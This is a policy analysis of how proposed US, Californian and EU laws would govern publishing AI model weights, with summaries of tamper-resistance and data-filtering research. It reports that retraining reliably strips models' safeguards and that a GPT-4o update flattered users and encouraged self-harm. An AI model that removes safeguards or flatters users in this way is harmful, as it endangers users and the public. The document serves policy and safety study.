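In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the draft text. Jacobs described the draft's emergency authority as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

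The secretary would receive that emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, who called this delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay would especially weaken a rule about weights. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, developers will have published models well beyond today's frontier before the standards apply, and those copies will remain in circulation.

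### The FRONTIER Act and the release of weights

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer publish weights without approval unless the secretary of commerce ordered it not to. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the original bill, H.R. 9925, with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

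The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals with weights in its definition of deploying a frontier model, which is making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A person who downloads weights can do all of these, so a developer could not claim that it had only shared a file and not deployed the model. The definition excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer might try to use this exclusion by describing a public download as a research release, but that would be hard to defend if anyone could download the file.

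The bill also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", even if the developer has not changed the model. A company that obtained a good assessment for a hosted model and later published the weights would therefore have to publish a new transparency report with the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. However, the definition covers only changes that make a new risk assessment necessary, so a developer could argue that its release did not require one. Officials would have 180 days after the bill became law to write criteria that settle such questions.

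The report does not give the government time to intervene, because a developer can publish it at the same time as the weights and does not need anyone's agreement. If the report revealed a serious danger, officials might read about it while thousands of people were downloading the model.

The bill accommodates open weights better than RAAIA in one respect. It requires large developers to explain how they protect "nonpublic model weights" from theft and tampering, so a company need not guard weights it has chosen to publish. Under RAAIA's theft criterion, leaving those weights unguarded would count against it.

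### Tiers that depend on the developer

The FRONTIER Act treats any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model. The duties for these models depend on the developer's size, and each level adds to the duties of the one before. The revenue and spending figures in the table cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
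|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model, or begun to | Publish a report before or when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register, publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organization to assess its safety work continuously |

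Registration resembles a license in form, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. But the statement covers only the company's identity, location, ownership and contact details, and the bill does not let officials reject the statement because a model is dangerous.

A developer's size is a poor guide to the risk of publishing weights, though it is a reasonable guide when the developer sells access to its model, since a larger company usually has more customers. Two companies could publish equally capable models and face different requirements. A company with revenue of $6 billion that has spent $12 billion on AI would need a verification organization, while one with revenue of $40 million that has spent $900 million would need only to publish its report and to report incidents. Anyone in the world could download either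 model, and a person planning an attack would have no reason to care which company made it.

The revenue test may favor companies that publish model weights, because a developer must exceed both figures to enter a higher tier, and giving a model away tends to earn less than selling access to it. A laboratory could spend $3 billion on open models, earn $45 million and stay in the lowest tier. The test would not favor a company such as Meta, whose advertising business brings in far more than the revenue limit.

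Officials could also raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ by regulation, but could not lower it. If better methods allowed a developer to build a dangerous model below the threshold, the developer could publish the weights without even a transparency report.

A person who fine-tunes a public model might have duties too. When a developer modifies a model, the bill counts the computing power used in the original training as well as in the modification. A hobbyist who downloaded a frontier model and trained it a little further would therefore have a model above the threshold. It is less clear whether the hobbyist would be a "frontier developer", because the bill applies that term to an entity that has trained a frontier model using the required computing power, and the original company did nearly all of the training. If regulators read the term broadly, thousands of people who post altered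 models would have to publish reports or risk heavy fines. A sensible regulator would read it narrowly, but Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

Verification organizations would be the main check on the largest developers. They would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh the catastrophic risk. Those benefits could include the benefits of openness, which RAAIA's section 8(k) also recognizes. The organizations would assess the company's overall safety work at least once every six months but would not approve individual releases.

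The organization could recommend that a company correct a weakness, and the company would have 14 days to explain how it was responding. If the company had already published the weights, it could correct the weakness only in future versions. The company could publish weights between assessments. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time, including after a substantial modification, but the bill does not require the company to wait for one before publishing.

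### Emergency orders before publication

The secretary of commerce could stop a release by finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control. A model would not meet this definition just by being close to the frontier, though RAAIA could make the same model wait for a permit because of its general capability alone.

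The secretary's order could restrict particular users, purposes or channels of access, or allow a release only with certain safeguards. It could therefore forbid a company to publish a model's weights while leaving its hosted service open. This would be a better remedy than shutting the model down if the model is manageable with filters but dangerous without them.

The process would begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The company would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order would expire after 45 days or seven days after the decision, whichever came first.

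A company that asked for a hearing on the tenth day might receive its answer on the fortieth, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final order. The final order would require a full written finding and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. Violating the order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who violated it willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

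These limits protect a developer from an order that continues without good reason, and they require the government to keep justifying the order. A permit system puts the burden on the company, which cannot publish until it has satisfied officials. Under an emergency order, the company can publish as soon as the government fails to renew the order, and the government would then have lost its only chance to prevent the release.

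Finding out in time is the harder problem for the secretary. A verification organization would have access to the largest developers' records and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. A smaller developer would have no such organization, so the secretary might not learn of its release until after it had happened.

An employee might warn the government, but the bill does little to encourage this. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the bill lets any member of the public report incidents confidentially but omits the whistleblower protections of an earlier bill. The reporting channel is also meant for critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or harm that has already occurred, and the bill does not list a plan to publish a dangerous model among them.

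The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also restrict the administration's current practice, which the MONITOR Act would make a legal requirement. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a frontier developer's work because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. A company could sue over any other action with that purpose or effect. An informal request like the one to OpenAI might still be allowed if the company was free to refuse or if the government had a less serious reason for it.

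### Why an order cannot recall public copies

If the government discovered the danger after publication, the secretary could order the developer to take down the file, stop releasing improved versions and stop using the model. The order would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted with the developer in the restricted activity.

That last group might include a website that continued to distribute the file for the developer. It would not include a student who downloaded the weights on the first day and runs them alone, because the student has no agreement with the developer. Nothing in the order requires the student to delete the copy. The group would also not include a stranger who reposts the file without any contact with the developer.

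An order also applies to any model that somebody makes by changing the original weights, and the text names fine-tuning, merging two models, and ways of shrinking a model so that it runs on smaller machines. This provision extends the order to more models but not to more people. It would stop the developer from evading an order by fine-tuning the model slightly and publishing it under a new name. If the student did the same thing independently, the order would not bind the student, even though the altered model would be of a kind it covers.

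The secretary could try to issue a separate order to the student, but the bill allows orders only against a frontier developer. The student would have to qualify as one through fine-tuning, which is the doubtful reading described above. Even then, the secretary would need the student's name and would have to repeat the process for every person with a copy.

Congress could go further and make it a crime to possess the weights after an order. This would probably deter businesses and universities, which have reputations to protect. It would do less to deter people already planning a serious crime, who are the main reason for the order.

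A developer might also use the existence of public copies to have the order lifted. The secretary must rescind an order to the extent that the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk if the order were lifted. The developer could argue that its own download page makes almost no difference because people can find the same file elsewhere. The secretary could reply that an official page still makes the model easier to find and that improved versions would add to the danger. The developer's argument would become stronger as copies spread, which would weaken the case for an order made after publication.

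### The revised FRONTIER Act and state law

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, has since proposed a revised version. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Hashim and colleagues reported that Trahan was still in talks with him. They said the new version still relies on independent verification organizations and gives the government power to block dangerous models. They called it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

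The change most relevant to weights concerns state regulation. The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office named laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind it targeted. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. None of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues considered a remarkable political shift.

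The July text would probably have barred states from requiring a safety certificate before a developer publishes weights, because its restriction on state audits extended to approvals for release. The revised bill would allow states to require one. A hosted service might respond by blocking customers in a state that did, but a developer that publishes weights cannot reliably keep them out of one state, so the strictest state could in practice set the rule for the whole country. Open developers may therefore lose more from the change than hosted services do, even though it does not mention weights.

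Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft among members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

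### The proposals compared

The table runs from the strictest control on release to the least strict. The FRONTIER entry refers to the July text.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | A planned publication of weights | Copies already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI's Action Plan | A powerful model, above a line set by the government | Lawmakers, by writing the ban | Illegal, possibly with a prison sentence | Remain in use, though reposting might be illegal |
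| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | The countries that join | Rules out new models above the limit, so there are none to publish | Remain usable on a small number of chips |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Needs approval, if posting weights counts as release | Approval comes too late to affect them |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or public deployment of a frontier model | Government evaluators and the secretary of commerce | Must meet federal standards, and the secretary can block it | Stopping the developer would not remove them |
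| FRONTIER Act | A report for any model above 10²⁶ operations; an order only for imminent catastrophic risk | The developer, unless the secretary of commerce intervenes | Lawful with a report; the secretary can suspend it for up to 45 days, then for 90 days at a time | An order binds the developer and those acting with it, but not independent users |

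## Safety duties that are hard to meet once weights are public

An order issued after publication doesn't affect the copies people already have, and many ordinary safety duties can't be applied to those copies either. A law that imposes these duties on high-tier models can therefore restrict publication without mentioning it, because developers have to keep the weights private to comply.

A developer can test a model, hire an auditor and protect the weights from theft before release, whatever it plans to do afterwards. Duties that depend on control over the finished model are harder to meet once the weights are public, and four of these are common. Drafters may not intend this difficulty, because most of these duties make good sense for a hosted service.

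### What the four duties demand

The duty to shut a model down is the clearest case. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and notes that withdrawing a published model can still make it much harder to get.

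A duty to know who uses the model requires a developer to check customers' identities and turn some of them away. As with RAAIA's criterion about customers, a developer that publishes weights can do this only for people who download the file from its own page. Its license can forbid certain people to use the model, but gives the developer no way to find out who those people are or whether they have a copy.

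Monitoring is harder still, because the developer of a downloaded model has no record of what people ask it. Casper and colleagues pointed out that an open-weight model often passes through several rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries, which makes it difficult to work out who is responsible for a harm. A duty to report misuse is easier to meet if it covers only incidents the developer learns about, for instance from victims, journalists or researchers. But this limit gives the developer little reason to look for incidents, and the regulator would hear of fewer of them than it would from a hosted service.

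The last duty is to prevent harmful modification. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but users can choose not to run them. Protections inside the model last longer, but Casper and colleagues concluded that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails have appeared since its release. OpenAI would have broken any law that required it to prevent such versions outright.

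### SB 1047 and the shutdown duty

Lawmakers and developers fought over these duties in California in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Senator Scott Wiener introduced that February, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Benesch, an early version required developers to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" of such models.

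Supporters of open models objected that only the developer of a closed model could meet the shutdown duty. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes the amendment that followed, ahead of a committee hearing set for June 18. The duty would no longer apply to a model that people obtained under "a license that was not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis". If anyone could get the weights by accepting the terms, the developer would not need to be able to shut those copies down.

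Under this wording, a company that used its discretion to lend its weights to ten chosen laboratories would still have needed a way to shut down their copies, but a company that published the same weights would not. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to require only what is feasible, since a company can write a shutdown clause into ten contracts, but it makes less sense as a safety measure because it exempts the riskier release.

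A later version replaced the test about licenses with one based on who controlled the copy. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that a full shutdown meant ending the training of the model and the operation of all copies and modified versions "controlled by the developer". Copies that other people ran from published weights were outside the developer's control, so the shutdown duty did not cover them.

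The drafters limited incident reporting similarly. Foley (2024), another law firm, described a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours if they affected the model or any modified version within the developer's control. The California Legislature's summary of one draft refers to versions in the developer's "custody, control, or possession".

The bill also placed the know-your-customer duty on companies that rent out computing power, which would have had to check any customer who bought enough of it to train a covered model. This spared open developers a task they could not perform, but the checks would have revealed little about who was using published weights, because running or fine-tuning a model takes far less computing power than training one.

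The fourth duty remained in the bill throughout. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor any modified version of it caused or materially enabled a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer's tests would have had to account for someone making the model more dangerous. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

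The bill would have made someone who fine-tuned a covered model responsible for the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A criminal group that spent $2 million retraining a public model to attack power grids would have had no duties under the bill, though other laws would apply to it. The original developer might have had to show in court that it had taken reasonable care to prevent such a version.

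Reasonable care is a familiar legal standard that does not require a developer to succeed in preventing harm. A developer could meet it by testing thoroughly and using the best protections available, if a reasonable person would accept the remaining risk. However, a court might well decide that no careful developer would publish the weights of a very dangerous model, knowing how easily others could remove the safeguards. The shutdown amendment therefore solved the most obvious problem for open developers but did not guarantee that they could publish.

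That may be why the amendments did not settle the dispute. The European Audiovisual Observatory quoted a letter to lawmakers in which Rob Sherman of Meta said the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". The legislature passed the bill, which went to Governor Gavin Newsom on September 9 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2024). He vetoed it later that month (Longterm Wiki), so no court had to decide what reasonable care requires of a company that publishes weights.

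### The European Union's exception for systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some requirements, but not if they have "systemic risk", its category for the most capable general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the documentation rules. Developers of ordinary open models need not keep the standard technical file for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers of open models with systemic risk must keep it, and also have the safety duties that apply to every model in that category.

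The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements, and developers may comply in other ways. Under the code, a developer monitors the model after release, reports serious incidents (within two days if they affect critical infrastructure) and takes corrective action if the risk becomes unacceptable. This can include restricting the model's use or withdrawing it from the market.

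A developer that publishes weights can still meet some of the code's safety duties. The code's monitoring methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching social media and public code repositories, none of which requires access to other people's machines. Under the code, developers should also give independent evaluators access to their models, and distributing a model publicly counts as one way to do this. The code's security measures against theft apply only until the developer publishes the model.

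Withdrawal from the market is less useful once a model's weights are public because it would not remove existing copies, so the decision before release matters more. Under the code, developers should go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people getting around the protections. That margin would have to be large for published weights, and a developer might need to assume that the model's refusals will not last.

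The European rules let the developer make the initial decision on whether to publish weights, whereas a permit system requires approval first. But the rules are stricter for open frontier models than they appear, because the Commission's powers include ordering a recall. Those powers were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties.

### Training models to resist tampering

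If a model's safeguards survived release, a regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by permitting publication on condition that the developer built them in. Researchers call such safeguards tamper-resistant, meaning that they should keep working after others modify the weights.

One approach is to train a finished model so that its refusals are hard to remove. Developers of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful retraining. Casper and colleagues found much worse results when other researchers do the testing, with the best methods holding for only several hundred steps (small adjustments of the weights). A regulator would therefore be unwise to rely on a developer's own tests of its safeguards.

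In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested protections against tampering on equal terms. They subjected 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defenses, to nine kinds of tampering. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They counted only tampering that reduced the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth, because a model that has lost its abilities is not much use to a criminal.

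Every model, including the five with defenses, could be pushed above 0.74. The most any defense lowered the worst result was 0.12, but that defended model was also much less capable before any tampering, scoring about 18% on the general test against 45% for the ordinary version. The researchers also applied seven defenses themselves to three models, and none of the defenses withstood every kind of tampering while keeping the model useful.

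Defenses did better against a weaker attack. In one case, a carefully tuned defense cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defenses might help if a business accidentally damages a model's safeguards, or if someone makes a halfhearted attempt to remove them. They would not help much against a determined attacker, since they failed against the full-strength attack. Most of the models tested had no more than 8 billion weights, though models with 32 and 70 billion were about as vulnerable in early tests.

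### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Hossain and colleagues studied only refusals. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A model that refuses to explain something still has the knowledge, and a little retraining can bring it out. Someone who wanted the same information from a model that never learned it would have to teach it the material.

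O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. A program searched the training documents for terms connected with biological threats. In the strictest version, it discarded every document containing two or more of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering increased the computing needed for training by less than 1%.

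The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and about as well on unrelated subjects. They remained substantially resistant when the researchers retrained them on material about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, using some 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Earlier defenses had failed after less than a tenth as much retraining.

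O'Brien and colleagues did not consider 10,000 training steps many in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expected good training material to be the greater obstacle. The dataset they used contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information, yet making it, along with related datasets and their tests, cost more than $200,000. Real instructions for making a weapon would be harder to collect.

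The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. An additional defense helped with this, but no combination of defenses they tried both addressed this weakness and withstood retraining. They noted that a person who can find the right document could often read it without the model's help. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can combine many documents into a plan.

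A more precise method removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make models ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute because their models, with at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent was about a thirtieth.

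The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for using the method on frontier models. Restoring the largest model's medical ability through retraining took 13 times as much text as reversing a leading method of erasing knowledge after training. But larger models recovered with less text relative to the amount used in their original training, so the protection might be relatively easier to undo in a very large model.

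Filtering was also ineffective for gpt-oss in an experiment cited by Casper and colleagues, who concluded that the details of the method matter a good deal. It seems to work best for whole fields of science or engineering, and it works poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from all kinds of text. Casper and colleagues left open whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from closely related useful ones, such as hacking from computer security.

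### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to make that separation in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. It announced the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by November 4. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and the simulated tasks the model practiced on, but kept general programming. It said it did not want to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

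In Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version of the model trained without the restrictions solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The released model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The restrictions made the released model fail about twice as many tasks as the unrestricted one. But it still scored almost 48 points higher than Kimi K3, even though Moonshot had removed the hacking material. The most likely explanation is that a model that becomes much better at programming also becomes better at breaking programs. If so, a developer could not remove most of the danger without giving up abilities that customers want. If regulators had used this test as one of RAAIA's benchmarks for high concern, the released model would still have been above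 the 80% threshold.

The 81% also describes the model as Moonshot built it. Someone with the weights could try to put the missing material back, starting from a model that already programs very well. In the biology and medicine experiments, by contrast, the researchers removed most of a subject and left little to build on. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with extensive further training. Moonshot had already published Kimi K3's weights under a restrictive license, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported. Filtering the later training data could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned.

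Moonshot could not have relied on Kimi K3's refusals instead. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that when American and British government evaluators tested the model, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks.

### Permit conditions that open weights could meet

A regulator that wanted to allow some publication would have to word its conditions carefully, because an open developer could meet some versions of each of the four duties today but not others.

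| Duty | A condition the developer could meet | A condition it could not meet |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stop training, close its own service and take down its own download page | Shut down every copy |
| Knowing users | Identify the people who test the model before publication | Identify everyone who runs the model |
| Monitoring and reporting | Watch public sources and report the incidents it learns of | Detect misuse of copies on other people's machines |
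| Harmful modification | Test how dangerous the model becomes when experts retrain it | Guarantee that its safeguards survive retraining |

Of the conditions that a developer could meet, testing a retrained model before release is probably the most valuable, because it shows the regulator what an attacker might have after publication. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, it delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests and trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release, so a permit rule could make a large difference by requiring them.

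A regulator could also require a limited preview before publication, during which the developer watches for unexpected uses. It could require a hidden mark in the weights as well, to help investigators identify a copy they have obtained and trace its origin after an incident. Present methods still have to trade off how hard the mark is to notice against how hard it is to remove.

A developer can filter its training data, and a regulator could check that it had done so, but the regulator could not yet assume that filtering had made a frontier model safe to publish. Filtering has worked best on small models and on subjects that are fairly easy to separate from others, and Kimi K3.1 Pro remained strong at hacking. A sensible condition would therefore limit what the model can do after experts have tried to restore the ability that filtering was meant to remove.

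On present evidence, a regulator could reasonably permit publication of a model whose risk is acceptable even without its safeguards. If the risk is acceptable only while the safeguards hold, no permit condition available today would make the model safe to publish, and the regulator would have to refuse the permit or limit the developer to a hosted service.

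## The marginal-risk argument for open release

Defenders of open release say regulators should decide whether a model's risk is acceptable by comparing it with what would happen if the developer kept the weights private. Criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and other models. If one more model would not help them much, a rule against publishing it would protect hardly anyone and would deprive the public of whatever good the model could do.

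### The six-step framework

The best-known version of this argument is in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024). Most of its 25 authors came from universities and nonprofits, though a few worked for companies that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. The paper defines marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open models compared with closed models, older technology or another relevant reference point. A marginal risk in this sense can be very large.

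They adapted their six-step method from threat modeling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. They applied the method to the use of AI to find software flaws that an attacker could exploit.

| Step | What the assessor does | Their answer for automated flaw-finding in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Name the misuse, who would attempt it and what resources they have | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers search software for flaws |
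| 2. Existing risk | Describe the danger without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw while defenders must deal with all of them |
| 3. Existing defenses | Describe how society protects itself now | Defenders scan their own software, use several layers of protection and pay people who report flaws |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Show what open models add | No known case of criminals succeeding at this with an open model |
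| 5. Ease of defense | Ask how defenders could respond to the added risk | Defenders can use the same models, for example to test software more thoroughly |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | State what the conclusion depends on | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models do not greatly favor attackers |

The fourth step also included a comparison of open models with closed ones. Monitoring a hosted model might not help much against this threat, because a criminal looking for flaws may ask the same questions as a security team.

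They concluded that the marginal risk was low for this threat, but when they applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open models let someone without any skill make them of a particular person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's test results have weakened the conclusion about hacking. Anyone repeating the six steps now would have to reconsider at least the last three.

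Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their framework. It does not cover dangers nobody has thought of, and they left out scenarios in which AI takes control from humans. It also has no way of weighing risks against benefits, so neither a low nor a high marginal risk settles whether to publish a model.

### The calculation

The definition can be written as a subtraction:

**Marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it**

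Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that could help criminals with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each successful attack costs $200,000. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Successful attacks per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI tools | 900 | $180 million |
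| People have today's tools and models, but not the new one | 1,000 | $200 million |
| The developer offers the new model only as a hosted service | 1,030 | $206 million |
| The developer publishes the weights | 1,080 | $216 million |

The marginal risk of publication is $16 million a year compared with not releasing the model at all, $10 million compared with a hosted service, and $36 million compared with a world without AI, although most of the $36 million comes from models that other people have already released. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the marginal risk if they use different baselines.

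Marginal risk can also be negative. If security teams used the published weights to prevent 100 of the 1,080 attacks, the harm would fall to $196 million, $4 million less than if the developer had released nothing. Defenders of open models often mean something like this when they say that openness improves security.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also prefers marginal risk mainly for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than new ones, such as an AI system escaping human control. For a new danger, there is little existing harm to subtract.

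Some researchers now estimate such figures in practice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes an attack, such as ransomware against a small company, and estimates the risk both if AI gave attackers no significant help and if every attacker in the scenario made full use of it. The difference resembles the $36 million in the example. It helps in deciding how worried to be about AI in general, but it does not show how much risk one release would add.

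Releasing a model that is only as capable as those already available can still add some risk, though usually less than releasing the first of its kind. A common shortcut is to compare the models' abilities and assume that an equally capable one adds no risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined when this assumption holds in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They studied companies that might weaken their safeguards because a rival's were weaker, but most of their reasoning also applies to publishing weights. For the assumption to hold, criminals would have to know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues thought the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Accidental harms, such as those from bad medical advice, also grow with the number of people using unsafe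 models.

### How NTIA used the idea

The US government adopted this approach in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden's executive order on AI had required. NTIA compared the risks of open models with those of existing technologies, including closed models and smaller models.

NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It added that a ban would make evidence harder to gather, because researchers and regulators learn about open models partly by studying them.

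NTIA therefore proposed a monitoring system in which the government would choose warning signs for each danger, set a threshold for each sign, and prepare possible responses. Closed models usually gain a new ability first, so officials would test them to see what open models might soon do. NTIA called the time before an open model gains the same ability the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best during this period.

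Under NTIA's approach, the government would consider acting if the signs crossed their thresholds and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Its options would include requiring a license before release, allowing a model only as a hosted service, and making websites remove restricted weights. NTIA accepted licensing in principle but wanted significant evidence of risk first. It also wanted officials to consider measures other than restricting models, such as controls on the physical materials needed for a weapon.

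This plan's weakness is its timing. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. If open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones, officials would have that long to notice a danger, agree on a response and put it into force. Monitoring can work only if the government already has the legal power to act on what it finds.

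### The benefits of open release

Defenders of open models usually cite both low risk and the benefits of having the weights, including for research. Kapoor and colleagues noted that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes it impossible for other scientists to repeat experiments on them. Safety filters also hinder some legitimate work, such as a study that simulated online behavior, including toxic comments.

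Open weights keep users' confidential data private and help smaller companies compete. Training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 rental prices, an expense companies avoided by downloading them. If companies build on a wider variety of models, a flaw in one is also less likely to affect everyone. Kapoor and colleagues compared reliance on a single model to reliance on a few computer chip designs, which had left much of the world exposed to the Meltdown and Spectre security flaws.

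They added caveats to most of these benefits. Researchers need the training data as well as the weights for some purposes, such as tracing where a model's biases come from. Open developers see less of how people use their models, which makes the models harder to improve. The economic benefits were "largely undocumented". The evidence for the benefits was also incomplete, so any precise comparison with the risks is doubtful.

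In July 2026, 25 companies and groups made the case for openness to Washington in a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. They warned against "premature restrictions" that would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that open models strengthen cybersecurity and speed up innovation (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*).

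OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the list of signatories at first, and Constantin observed that these companies would gain most from a crackdown on open models. OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. The original signatories also have interests of their own, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Hugging Face distributes the models.

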